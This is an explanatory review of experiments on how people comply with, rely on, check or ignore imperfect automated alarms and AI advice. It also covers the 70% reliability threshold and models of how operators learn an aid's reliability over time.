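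Matching may also be a compromise between tasks, in which the operator answers some alarms out of duty and ignores others to get on with the ordering. The fourth experiment showed that workload matters. But when the PPV was below 0.5, students who could not check would have made better decisions about the containers, and had more time for orders, if they had ignored every alarm. A compromise makes sense for them only if they valued answering alarms in some way that the points did not reflect.

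People may also be looking for patterns. An operator who expects a true alarm after a run of false ones will answer some alarms and ignore others, and could easily respond at close to the matching rate. Manzey and colleagues presented the alarms in random order and consider it highly unlikely that anyone used a pattern to guess correctly. Students may still have searched for one, but the experiments did not test what they expected from one alarm to the next. Schuler notes that researchers still disagree about whether matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty or a cognitive limitation.

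Mistaken beliefs about the PPV explain at most part of the students' behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey asked the students after practice how often the alarms had been true. Those at 0.1 guessed too high, which could account for some of their unnecessary responses. Those at 0.7 guessed too low, yet even the students in between at that PPV went on to answer 84% of alarms. Perceived PPV still predicted how often a student responded, with a correlation of 0.65. Trust ratings predicted this much less well, with a correlation of 0.35, and did not explain the link between perceived PPV and behaviour.

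Operators with their own evidence have a better reason to mix their responses, but they are often not very good at spotting the aid's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found experimentally that people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and that the advice was correct in about two-thirds of these. Richer displays changed how often people accepted correct advice but did not detectably help them catch wrong advice. McCarley (2020) compared people's performance with several models of how they might combine their own judgement with an aid's. Even when the aid was quite accurate, with a *d′* of 3, their performance was close to that of the least efficient model, and they made poorer use of the aid than people working in pairs make of each other.

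### Trends across studies and the 70% threshold

Schuler's meta-analysis combines 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Each 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) went with a 7.4-point rise in acting on alarms without checking (blind compliance) and a 5.2-point fall in checking them. Each 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct (NPV) went with an 8.9-point rise in trusting silences without checking (blind reliance) and a 9.0-point fall in checking them.

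There is much less evidence on checking than on blind following. The slope for compliance comes from 12 articles and the slope for reliance from nine, while the slopes for checking come from only three articles on alarms and two on silences. Even slopes this steep don't establish that most people match, because the data are group averages. They would look much the same if each improvement in the aid moved a few more people from never following to always following.

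Schuler also looks at where the lines for checking and blind following cross, and interprets this as the point where operators switch from one to the other. The lines cross at about 70% for alarms and 60% for silences. These points probably depend on how many tasks people have. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, blind compliance became more common than checking at a PPV between 0.7 and 0.9 when students had two tasks, and between 0.5 and 0.7 when they had three.

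The 70% figure was already well known in this field for another reason. Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Designers could take this to mean that an aid that is right less than 70% of the time is worse than no aid.

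The two thresholds measure different things, although Schuler remarks on how close they are. His 70% is the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) at which people stop checking alarms, while Wickens and Dixon's threshold is the overall accuracy at which an aid begins to improve performance.

The main challenge to the 70% threshold came from Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), who worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration and wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. In *Separation Management*, they repeated the analysis with some different studies and measured the size of each effect in standard deviations. This was a better measure than the original scores for statistical significance, which depend heavily on how many people took part. The crossover barely moved,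 to 0.65, but the confidence interval now ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

It was so wide because aids with similar reliabilities had very different effects. An aid with 60% reliability lowered performance by 2.4 standard deviations in a simulated flight, while one with 67% reliability raised it by 3.2 standard deviations in a visual search task. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there is no crossover. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid. In one visual search study, only 23% of alarms were true, yet the aid improved performance by more than one standard deviation.

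Later evidence doesn't re-establish a firm threshold for how reliable an aid must be to help. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable helped people tell signals from noise, while a 60% reliable aid did not. This result is compatible with a threshold anywhere between 60% and 85%, or with a benefit that grows gradually and is too small to detect at 60%.

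*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect the threshold to vary. In its model, the value of an AI's help depends on how good the person is and how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the two have mostly the same information, relying on the AI alone is better as soon as it is more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps only moderately, the person and the AI together can still do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is somewhat more accurate than the person.

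*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI systems shouldn't be dismissed as unsafe just because they are only 60–70% accurate. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI independently spots 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). This is a fair point about aids used as a second check, but it leaves out false alarms and assumes that the researcher acts on every hazard the AI identifies. That assumption is doubtful when many of the AI's warnings are false, since many people in these experiments ignored most of their alarms. People can also make the opposite mistake. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) warn in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* that operators may keep depending on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it.

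How people respond to an aid can therefore determine whether it helps them, even if its reliability stays the same. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which a person is right 60% of the time alone and receives advice that is right 70% of the time. Considering the advice leaves less time to work out an answer, so the person's accuracy falls to 40% when they reject it. If they accept half of the advice, they are right only 55% of the time, which is worse than having no aid. They need to accept more than two-thirds of it to do better than they would alone. Someone who matched their acceptance rate to the aid's reliability, accepting 70% of the advice, would be right 61% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always accepted it.

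## How strategies shift with experience

Operators often respond quite differently at the end of a session than at the start, as Schuler and Yang found when they compared the four quarters of their drone mission. Their aid raised 30 alarms, 21 of them true (a PPV of 0.70). It gave no alarm on the other 70 trials and was right on 59 of them (an NPV of 0.84).

| Trials | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Tracking score | Detection score | Near-total compliers | Near-total reliers |
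|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 156 | 102 | 4 | 8 |
| 26–50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 182 | 99 | 8 | 10 |
| 51–75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 200 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 76–100 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 202 | 99 | 16 | 20 |

The last two columns show how many of the 41 students followed more than 90% of alarms or silences without checking. The highest possible scores in a quarter were 250 for tracking and 125 for detection.

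The students earned about 43 more points in the last quarter than in the first, and all of the gain came from steering. Their detection scores did not improve. The aid could save students from having to check the photographs, but it could not make those who checked them any more accurate. The share of time students spent on the tracking display rose from 89% to 94%.

Schuler and Yang conclude that most operators eventually follow the aid or discard it. They have good evidence for the first outcome but weak evidence for the second, because the students who rarely complied blindly include those who checked every alarm. The number of students who rarely complied blindly also did not grow, going from 19 in the first quarter to 15 in the last. The growth in near-total compliance came mostly from students who had been in the middle.

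### Five aids of different quality

Schuler then ran the mission with 125 new students, 25 for each of the five aids described earlier, whose PPVs ranged from 0.18 to 0.67. This time he counted ignoring and checking separately. He again told the students nothing about how often the aid was right.

A correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing, so real threats and false alarms carried equal stakes. Schuler estimates that each check reduced the tracking score by 3.97 points. With these payoffs, a check that loses more than 2.5 points is not worthwhile at any PPV. The best policy was therefore to comply with every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5, ignore every alarm if it was below, and rely on every silence.

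The table compares the average value of each response to an alarm with what the students did in the first and last quarters:

| PPV | Points: comply | Points: ignore | Points: check | Complied blindly | Ignored | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.08 → 0.36 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| 0.33 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.32 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.54 |
| 0.46 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
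| 0.57 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.65 → 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.65 → 0.44 |

Students moved toward the best policy but stopped well short of it. Blind compliance fell where alarms were mostly false and rose where they were mostly true. Checking declined in every group, but students were still checking between 40% and 65% of alarms at the end. If Schuler's estimate of the cost of checking is right, even the wrong blind response was worth more than a check in every group but the first.

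The group with a PPV of 0.67 closely matches the earlier experiment, where the PPV was 0.70 and blind compliance also ended at 0.54. Students in this group hardly ever ignored an alarm. This suggests that the 15 students in the earlier experiment who rarely complied blindly were mostly checking the alarms rather than ignoring them.

Schuler identifies the group with a PPV of 0.46 as the only one whose compliance did not converge on the best rate, because its blind compliance rose even though ignoring was the best policy. These students were still improving in points, since blind compliance mostly replaced checks, which were worth 1.3 points less. Ignoring was worth only 0.4 points more than complying.

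The students at 0.46 also checked far more than anyone else. Schuler suggests that the aid's performance seemed ambiguous to them and left them uncertain. However, they were already checking 85% of alarms in the first 25 trials, which included only about 13 alarms. The group at 0.57, whose alarms were almost as ambiguous, began at 65%. Checking then fell by 20 percentage points at 0.46, 25 at 0.57 and 21 at 0.67. The group at 0.46 may have started with more habitual checkers by chance, and then adapted much like the groups at 0.57 and 0.67.

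At the individual level, experience led some consistent checkers to stop checking, but it did not make many inconsistent students consistent. In the first quarter, 68 of the 125 students gave the same response to at least 90% of alarms, and by the last quarter this had risen only to 74. Over the same period, the number who checked nearly every alarm fell from 59 to 45, while the number who complied with nearly every alarm rose from 9 to 20 and the number who ignored nearly every alarm rose from none to 9.

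Students also found it harder to ignore bad alarms than to follow good ones. Ignoring every alarm was the best policy for 75 students, but only nine were doing so by the end. Complying with every alarm was best for the other 50, and 15 were doing so by the end. This fits the reluctance to ignore alarms that Manzey and colleagues saw in their chemical plant study.

Students in all five groups became more likely to trust a silence without checking, by 11 to 20 percentage points. The number who almost never checked silences grew from 12 to 45. But 36 students were still checking almost every silence at the end, which was a bigger mistake than checking alarms. In the group with a negative predictive value of 0.87, for example, checking a silence lost about 3.3 points on balance, while checking an alarm lost 1.7.

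Schuler reports that most of the adjustment came in the first half of the session. This fits the group with the worst alarms, whose blind compliance fell from 0.26 to 0.10 by the second quarter and hardly moved afterwards. It doesn't fit the group at 0.57, whose blind compliance rose by 6 points between the first two quarters and by another 17 over the next two. Those students were still changing when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where they would have settled.

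Average trust did not change significantly over the session. In the group with the worst alarms, it was 0.48 in both the first and last quarters, while blind compliance fell by more than 75%. One likely reason is that students gave a single trust rating for an aid whose alarms were nearly always false and whose silences were nearly always right. They could have become more confident in the silences and less confident in the alarms without changing that rating.

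### How much of the shift is real

Dividing a session into quarters leaves few alarms in each. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, each quarter had seven or eight, so a student had to comply with all of them to pass the 90% mark. In a quarter with seven alarms, a student who complied with 80% of alarms at random would have a 0.21 probability of complying with all seven, and one who matched the PPV of 0.70 would have a 0.08 probability.

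Matching can't account for the 16 students who complied with nearly all of the alarms in the last quarter. If all 41 students had been matching, only about three should have complied that often. The spread of individual compliance rates supports the same conclusion without relying on a cutoff. If every student had complied with a random 54% of alarms, the standard deviation in the last quarter would have been about 0.18. It was 0.46, close to the maximum of about 0.50, which would require every student to comply with either all of the alarms or none.

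Chance is more of a problem when tracing individuals from one quarter to the next. Someone who steadily complies with 80% of alarms will move in and out of the extreme category and seem to be changing strategy. Chance also makes groups harder to compare when they receive different numbers of alarms. In the five-aid experiment, the group with the lowest PPV had about 11 alarms per quarter and the group with the highest had about 15. Someone with an 80% compliance rate would count as extreme 32% of the time in the first group and 17% of the time in the second. Schuler acknowledges that small sets of trials can make behaviour look extreme, and suggests using a smoothed average instead.

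The estimate of how many tracking points students lost by checking is less reliable. Schuler compared tracking scores on trials with and without a check, but the students chose when to check. They checked more in the early trials, when they were also worse at steering, and habitual checkers may have been poorer at steering throughout. Both would make the estimate too high. Students may also have picked easy moments to look away, which would make it too low. The time they spent away from the tracking display works out at roughly two seconds per check. Losing 40% of the available tracking points for that seems like a lot, although the scoring penalised large drifts heavily.

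If a check really lost a student 2 points, it would be best to check alarms with a PPV between 0.4 and 0.6, so the students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.46 and 0.57 would have been wrong to move away from checking. The conclusion about silences is much safer, because even with the least dependable silences, which were right 75% of the time, a check would have been worthwhile only if it lost the student less than 1.25 points.

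Schuler's calculation also leaves out the points that students lost by reporting a real threat slowly. A report after one second earned 4.5 points instead of 5, which raises the PPV at which complying and ignoring earn the same points from 0.5 to about 0.53. If reports took 2.5 seconds, that threshold would be 0.57, and the fourth group would have scored as well by ignoring its alarms as by complying.

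The results are also hard to interpret because the base rate of threats changed along with the PPV and NPV. Students with the worst alarms might have learned that alarms are usually false or just that threats are rare, and either lesson would lead to fewer reports. In the three groups with a PPV below 0.5, the best policy was to ignore the aid and never look for or report a threat. That would have been right on 70% to 90% of trials, while the aid was right on 62% to 66%.

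The different base rates also make the final scores a poor guide to who had the best strategy. The two groups with the least accurate aids scored highest, averaging about 280 points per quarter compared with 253 to 258 in the other groups. Schuler attributes this partly to their better strategies, but he also notes that students lost points for delay only when there was a threat to report. Groups with fewer threats would therefore have scored higher even with identical strategies.

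Tracking scores in every group rose by 35 to 53 points between the first quarter and the last. If each check lowered the tracking score by 3.97 points, the fall in checking explains between 30% and 49% of that gain, depending on the group. The rest presumably came from practice with the joystick or from quicker checks. So students did use some of the aid's help to improve their tracking, but less than the scores suggest.

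Practice might also have caused some of the fall in checking, for example if students grew tired of switching displays or became absorbed in a task they were getting good at. But practice can't easily explain why blind compliance fell in two groups and rose in three. That pattern must depend on something the students learned about the alarms or the threats. The rise in blind reliance is weaker evidence of such learning because it occurred in every group, as would be expected if checking declined generally.

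Two other experiments that Schuler discusses suggest that practice doesn't fully explain the change in how people respond to silences either. In one, students flew the same mission after being told something about the aid's reliability. Their tracking improved between the first and second halves of a 50-trial block, but their rates of following and checking did not change significantly. In the other, by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), people classified underwater vessels with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Their acceptance of its advice rose even though they had no second task to practise.

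### When experience leads to more checking

The drone students checked a lot at first and then cut back. People who start out trusting an unreliable alarm when it is silent need to check more as they go. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) tested this in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* with 65 students in a simulated cockpit at the Technical University of Berlin. The students steered with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and watched four engine gauges. In each of three ten-minute blocks, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge out of its normal range, and the student had ten seconds to reset it.

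One group watched the gauges unaided. The other four groups had a red warning light that never gave a false alarm but missed one, two, four or five of the 16 malfunctions in each block, depending on the group. The experimenters told these students that the light was not perfectly reliable, but not how often it failed. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Students with the two better lights looked at the gauges relatively little, and this stayed the same in all three blocks. Students with the worst light and those with no light looked at the gauges more and more. For the group with the worst light, the increase occurred only while the light was off, as Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts for an alarm that misses events but never raises a false alarm. By the end, this group looked at the gauges as much as the students with no light.

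The extra looking helped students catch malfunctions the light missed. Unaided students caught 73% of malfunctions, while students and the light together caught 91% with the worst light and 96% with the best. The differences between the four aided groups were not statistically significant. These figures imply that students with the worst light caught about 70% of the malfunctions it missed, close to the unaided students' overall rate. Students with the best light caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, but it missed so few that this hardly affected the total.

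Students with the worst light began the steering task with the smallest tracking error of any group but got worse, while every other group improved, until all five were about level in the last block. Onnasch and colleagues attribute this to the effort of watching the gauges. Some of the decline could be regression to the mean, since a group of 13 students that happens to start unusually well will often do less well later. The eye-tracking data make their interpretation more convincing, because attention to the steering display fell at the same time. The researchers also warn that half an hour may be too short to show the full effect, as people could tire of such close monitoring over a working day.

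The Berlin students adapted without the trial-by-trial feedback that the drone students had. If a student didn't notice a malfunction, it reset itself after ten seconds and the student was never told about it. Students could learn that the light had failed to signal a malfunction only by checking the gauges while the light was off.

A series of experiments with a simulated combine harvester tested a much better aid. Sanchez (2006) describes the method in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*. For an hour, participants kept a drifting square inside a box while a collision warning system tried to detect deer. Holding down the spacebar showed the view ahead but disabled the steering keys. The hour had 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was right on 229 of them, or 95.4%. Ten of the 11 errors were false alarms for some participants and misses for others.

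Participants lost an acre of crop for each collision, each needless manoeuvre and every 15 seconds that the square strayed over the line. In the false-alarm version, 50 of 60 alarms were true, so complying blindly lost an average of a sixth of an acre per alarm, the same as 2.5 seconds of bad steering. A quick look usually led to less bad steering than that, so alarms were worth checking even though the aid was right 95% of the time. By contrast, the drone students should have complied blindly with alarms that were true only 57% of the time. In the version with misses, 50 of 51 alarms were true, so checking them was worthwhile only if a look caused less than about 0.3 seconds of bad steering.

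Sanchez found that, over time, participants developed distinct patterns of checking depending on which kind of error the aid made and whether it was sounding an alarm. *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) reports this work with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older adults also adjusted to the aid, but took longer.

Twenty young men who had driven tractors and combines checked the alarms more often than people without farming experience. They may have brought habits from real machinery, where a driver normally looks before swerving. But they took part in a separate experiment in Iowa and Illinois, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

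Sanchez plotted the percentage of people who checked at each of the 240 events, so he did not have to judge a strategy from seven or eight alarms. He had seen the value of this in a 2004 study by Johnson. In that study, younger adults' average rate of checking over the session was the same whether the aid's errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms. But plotting the checks over time suggested that people checked more during alarms if the errors were mostly false alarms, and more during silences if they were mostly misses.

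Each point on an event-by-event curve is an average over people, so the curve can't show whether individuals stop checking gradually or abruptly. Dividing the data into quarters shows how individuals change, but gives only a rough idea of when. Researchers would need many more alarms per person to see both.

### Over days and weeks

All of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, not counting instructions and practice. Studies in which people return for several sessions are newer and mostly concern AI advice. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* reports six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions. The AI was better at the task than the participants. As participants gained experience, the estimates they made before seeing its advice moved closer to that advice.

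This kind of adaptation did not appear in the alarm experiments. The participants seem to have learned from the AI how to rate companies, so they would agree with it more often even if they gave its advice no more weight than before.

Most participants still gave a final answer somewhere between their own estimate and the AI's. *The Confidence Equation*, the Journal of Management Studies' summary of the same research, reports that nobody ended up deferring to the AI completely and attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust it too little. That may be right, but some compromise is sensible even when the AI is the better estimator, because a weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either if the person and the AI make different mistakes. An operator facing an alarm usually can't compromise this way, which may be one reason extreme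 policies are so much more common with alarms.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis completed in Eindhoven in December 2025, follows people for longer. In one experiment, participants planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. The thesis also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

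Across these studies, people did not always adapt well when the AI became better or worse. Certain early experiences anchored their behaviour, so for a time they accepted too much or too little of its advice. Trust ratings and behaviour also changed differently, much as they did among Schuler's students. People grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became more familiar with it. The thesis treats this as evidence that trust can recover, but cautions that the recovery may not always be appropriate. Greater tolerance is reasonable if people have learned that the errors are rare or harmless, but it is a problem if they have only become used to them.

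## How people learn an aid's reliability from its successes and errors

An operator who doesn't know how often an aid is right has to work it out from one outcome after another. The simplest model of how people do this is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the surprise that the operator adds to the old estimate.

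Suppose an operator starts with an estimate of 0.50 and has a learning rate of 0.2. Over five trials, the aid makes one error:

| Trial | Aid | Surprise | 0.2 × surprise | Delta-rule estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | +0.40 | +0.08 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Right | +0.32 | +0.06 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Wrong | −0.74 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
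| 5 | Right | +0.40 | +0.08 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The error on trial 4 returns the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability to its level after trial 1. An error surprises someone who expects the aid to be right more than a success does, so it changes the estimate more.

The last column shows Bayesian counting, in which the operator keeps a tally of successes and errors. The tally starts with *p* imaginary successes and *q* imaginary errors, which represent what the operator believed beforehand. The estimate is then

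(*p* + successes) / (*p* + *q* + outcomes so far)

In the table, *p* and *q* are both 2, so the estimate after trial 4 is (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.63. Updating the estimate this way is equivalent to using a delta rule with a learning rate that shrinks with experience. The rate on trial *t* is 1/(*p* + *q* + *t*), or 1/5 on the first trial, 1/9 on the fifth and 1/104 on the hundredth. An error on the hundredth trial would lower an estimate of 0.90 by less than one percentage point, compared with 18 points under the fixed-rate delta rule.

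The order of outcomes affects only the delta-rule estimate. That estimate would have ended at 0.75 if the error had come first and at 0.64 if it had come last, while the Bayesian estimate would have been 0.67 either way. The delta rule gives the latest outcome a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. Older outcomes therefore have less and less influence on the estimate.

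Forgetting old outcomes is a disadvantage if the aid's reliability never changes. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate for an aid that is right 90% of the time keeps varying with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. But forgetting helps a lot if reliability does change. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time for 40 trials and then 30% of the time for the next 40. At the end, the Bayesian counter from the table would still estimate its reliability at 60%, while the delta-rule operator would have made nearly 90% of the adjustment within ten trials of the drop.

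### Tracking an aid that changes

In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, undergraduates classified vessels on a map into six types. After each classification, they rated their confidence in it, saw an automated recommendation and decided whether to accept it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The aid's reliability changed during most versions of the task, and nobody told the students when:

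| Experiment | Vessels | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | Switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, or stayed at 75% |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

The students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The latest outcome also had a large effect on their estimates. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the second and third experiments, in which a period of low reliability continued to lower the students' estimates after the aid had become reliable again.

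Students accepted more advice when they rated the aid's reliability above their own. People who are slow to update their estimate of an aid's reliability should therefore also be slow to change how much they use it. But Hutchinson and colleagues also found that acceptance and perceived reliability diverged after a period of low reliability, so the students' estimates cannot fully explain how much advice they accepted.

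Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used the estimates of 240 of these students to compare eight models of learning. They fitted every model to each student separately and scored it with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The best overall was a "two-kernel" delta rule, in which a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate at the same time:

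- slow estimate = old slow estimate + α_slow × (outcome − old slow estimate)
- fast estimate = old fast estimate + α_fast × (outcome − old fast estimate)

The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold *T*, because a large gap suggests that the aid has changed.

In the group whose aid started at 90% in the first experiment, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose both estimates are at 0.80 and the aid then makes two errors in a row before getting one right:

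| Aid | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Right | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

One error hardly changes the reported estimate, a second more than halves it, and a single success restores it. Real students were probably less erratic, since the example uses averages of fitted values, which may not describe any one person well. The example still shows how the model combines strong reactions to recent events with a stable long-run estimate. Strickland and colleagues found that an ordinary delta rule could not do both, because a learning rate high enough to match the students' reactions to the latest outcome was too high to fit their slower learning across the session.

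The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups and came second in the other only because of one student who responded unusually. Results varied much more between individual students. For 83% of them, one of the models was clearly best. Among these students, the two-kernel rule was best for only 17% to 48%, depending on the group. Bayesian counting was best for at most 9%, which makes sense because it gives recent outcomes no extra weight.

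Some students seemed not to learn. In the group whose aid dropped from 90% to 70%, a model with a fixed estimate was the best for 47% of the clear cases. These students may still have been paying attention. The experimenters had told everyone in the third experiment that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and a student in this group who kept believing that would have been right for 120 of the 160 vessels.

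Other students best fit a model in which people keep their estimate until they have enough evidence that it is wrong, and then change it in one step. Gallistel and colleagues proposed this "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" model in 2014. Forsgren and colleagues later argued that the sudden steps in Gallistel's data might come partly from the response slider, which stayed where the participant had last left it and so made it easy to report no change. The slider in the vessel experiments reset to 50% before every estimate, which removed the incentive to leave it alone but may have pulled the estimates towards 50%.

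The students also generally lowered their estimate of the aid's reliability after an error, even when they should have raised it. The experimenters fixed the number of errors in each block, so in a block of ten vessels with exactly one error, the aid was certain to be right for the rest of the block after that error. A student who noticed this would have raised their estimate.

All of these models track a single number, the aid's overall accuracy. With an alarm, the operator has to learn the PPV and the NPV separately, and each alarm or silence gives information about only one of them. Schuler and Yang's drone mission had 30 alarms and 70 silences. If students had updated both estimates with a learning rate of 0.03, they would have closed about 60% of the gap between their initial estimate and the true value for alarms, and 88% for silences. Operators may therefore learn about alarms more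 slowly because they hear fewer of them. They may also learn more slowly when they are busy, whereas the students who classified vessels had no other task and received feedback every time.

### Beliefs about AI that do not appear to move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people learn about an AI that does several tasks. They recruited 240 American adults online for three tasks of ten trials each, in varying order. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time when judging grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either handed the question to the AI or answered it themselves. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

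Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after one correct answer from the AI and after one incorrect answer. Biswas and colleagues used these responses to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief. For example, someone who starts at 60% and would move to 64% after a success or 54% after an error holds that initial belief as firmly as if it were based on nine earlier outcomes. The researchers then calculated how far a Bayesian with the same initial belief, held equally firmly, would move after each real outcome.

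Participants adjusted in the right direction, but only about half as much as the Bayesian benchmark. In the main analysis, the slope relating their changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.52, and a slope of 1 would be a perfect match. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as conservatism, a familiar tendency to react too little to evidence. But the benchmark depended on what participants had said they would do, so the result could also mean that people exaggerate how much a single outcome will affect them.

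*The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. The slope was 0.49 across all trials and 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08) across those where the report changed. The overall slope therefore averages many trials with no visible change and a smaller number with changes of nearly the Bayesian size.

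It would be a mistake to conclude that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. An unmoved report can hide real learning, and the next report that does move can then make the learning look faster than it was. Suppose someone has a belief of 70%, follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, and always rounds to the nearest 10% when asked. The AI is then right four times in a row:

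| Success | Actual belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 70% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 80% |

This person learns a little every time, but three of the four reports stay the same. The fourth jumps by 10 points when the belief has risen by only 1.3. An estimate based only on the reports that changed would therefore greatly overstate how much this person learns from one outcome. Biswas and colleagues make a similar point and describe the 0.95 as a way of breaking down the average rather than a measure of learning.

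Other results from the reanalysis suggest that rounding isn't the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their report in any of the 30 trials. Relative to their reported beliefs, the feedback they saw was as surprising as everyone else's. Both groups' reports started about equally far off, but by the end of a task these participants were off by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. Someone learning normally and rounding to the nearest 10% should not have ended up so far from the truth. These participants may have learned nothing, or may have stopped bothering to report what they had learned.

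People were more likely to change their reports after more surprising outcomes, as we would expect from either rounding or real inertia. Confidence, interest in thinking hard and knowledge of AI did not reliably predict whose reports stayed the same. Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of learning, but ten trials per task were too few to tell most of them apart. When they simulated data from a model and fitted all the candidates to it, they identified the correct one 60% of the time for the model with no learning, but only 4% to 16% of the time for several others. They found that the no-learning model best described 35.5% of the runs of reports, but with such unreliable identification, this result only summarizes how the reports looked and can't identify which people failed to learn.

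Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one about 3 points higher. Part of this could reflect some people giving higher ratings to everything, although the analysis allows for stable differences between people. The AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's initial beliefs in the next when the analysis left out their beliefs at the end of the earlier task. This is more convincing evidence of transfer because the order of the tasks was random, so a tendency to give high ratings can't easily explain it.

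Biswas and colleagues count any such transfer as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated. This seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and they might reasonably expect a system that answers 90% of picture questions correctly to plan trips better than one that answers 30%. Carrying over 3 points in every 10 could be sensible for someone who knows nothing about how the AI's skills vary. It becomes a mistake when people have good reason to expect a system to be strong in one area and weak in another.

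### What one success or error does to trust

Trust ratings also change from trial to trial. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory on 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one new one. Participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

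| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Errors lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it. A delta rule with a single learning rate can produce this pattern, although researchers often attribute it to a special sensitivity to failure. Final trust averaged about 71 across the three groups. From that level, a learning rate of 0.06 would raise trust by 1.7 points after a success and lower it by 4.3 points after an error. Both changes are within the range that Yang and colleagues observed.

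If that explanation is right, an error should have lowered trust more in the group with the 90% aid (final trust 82) than in the group with the 70% aid (final trust 57). The researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. But the delta rule predicts a difference of only about 1.5 points, which would be hard to detect with 75 people split between three groups.

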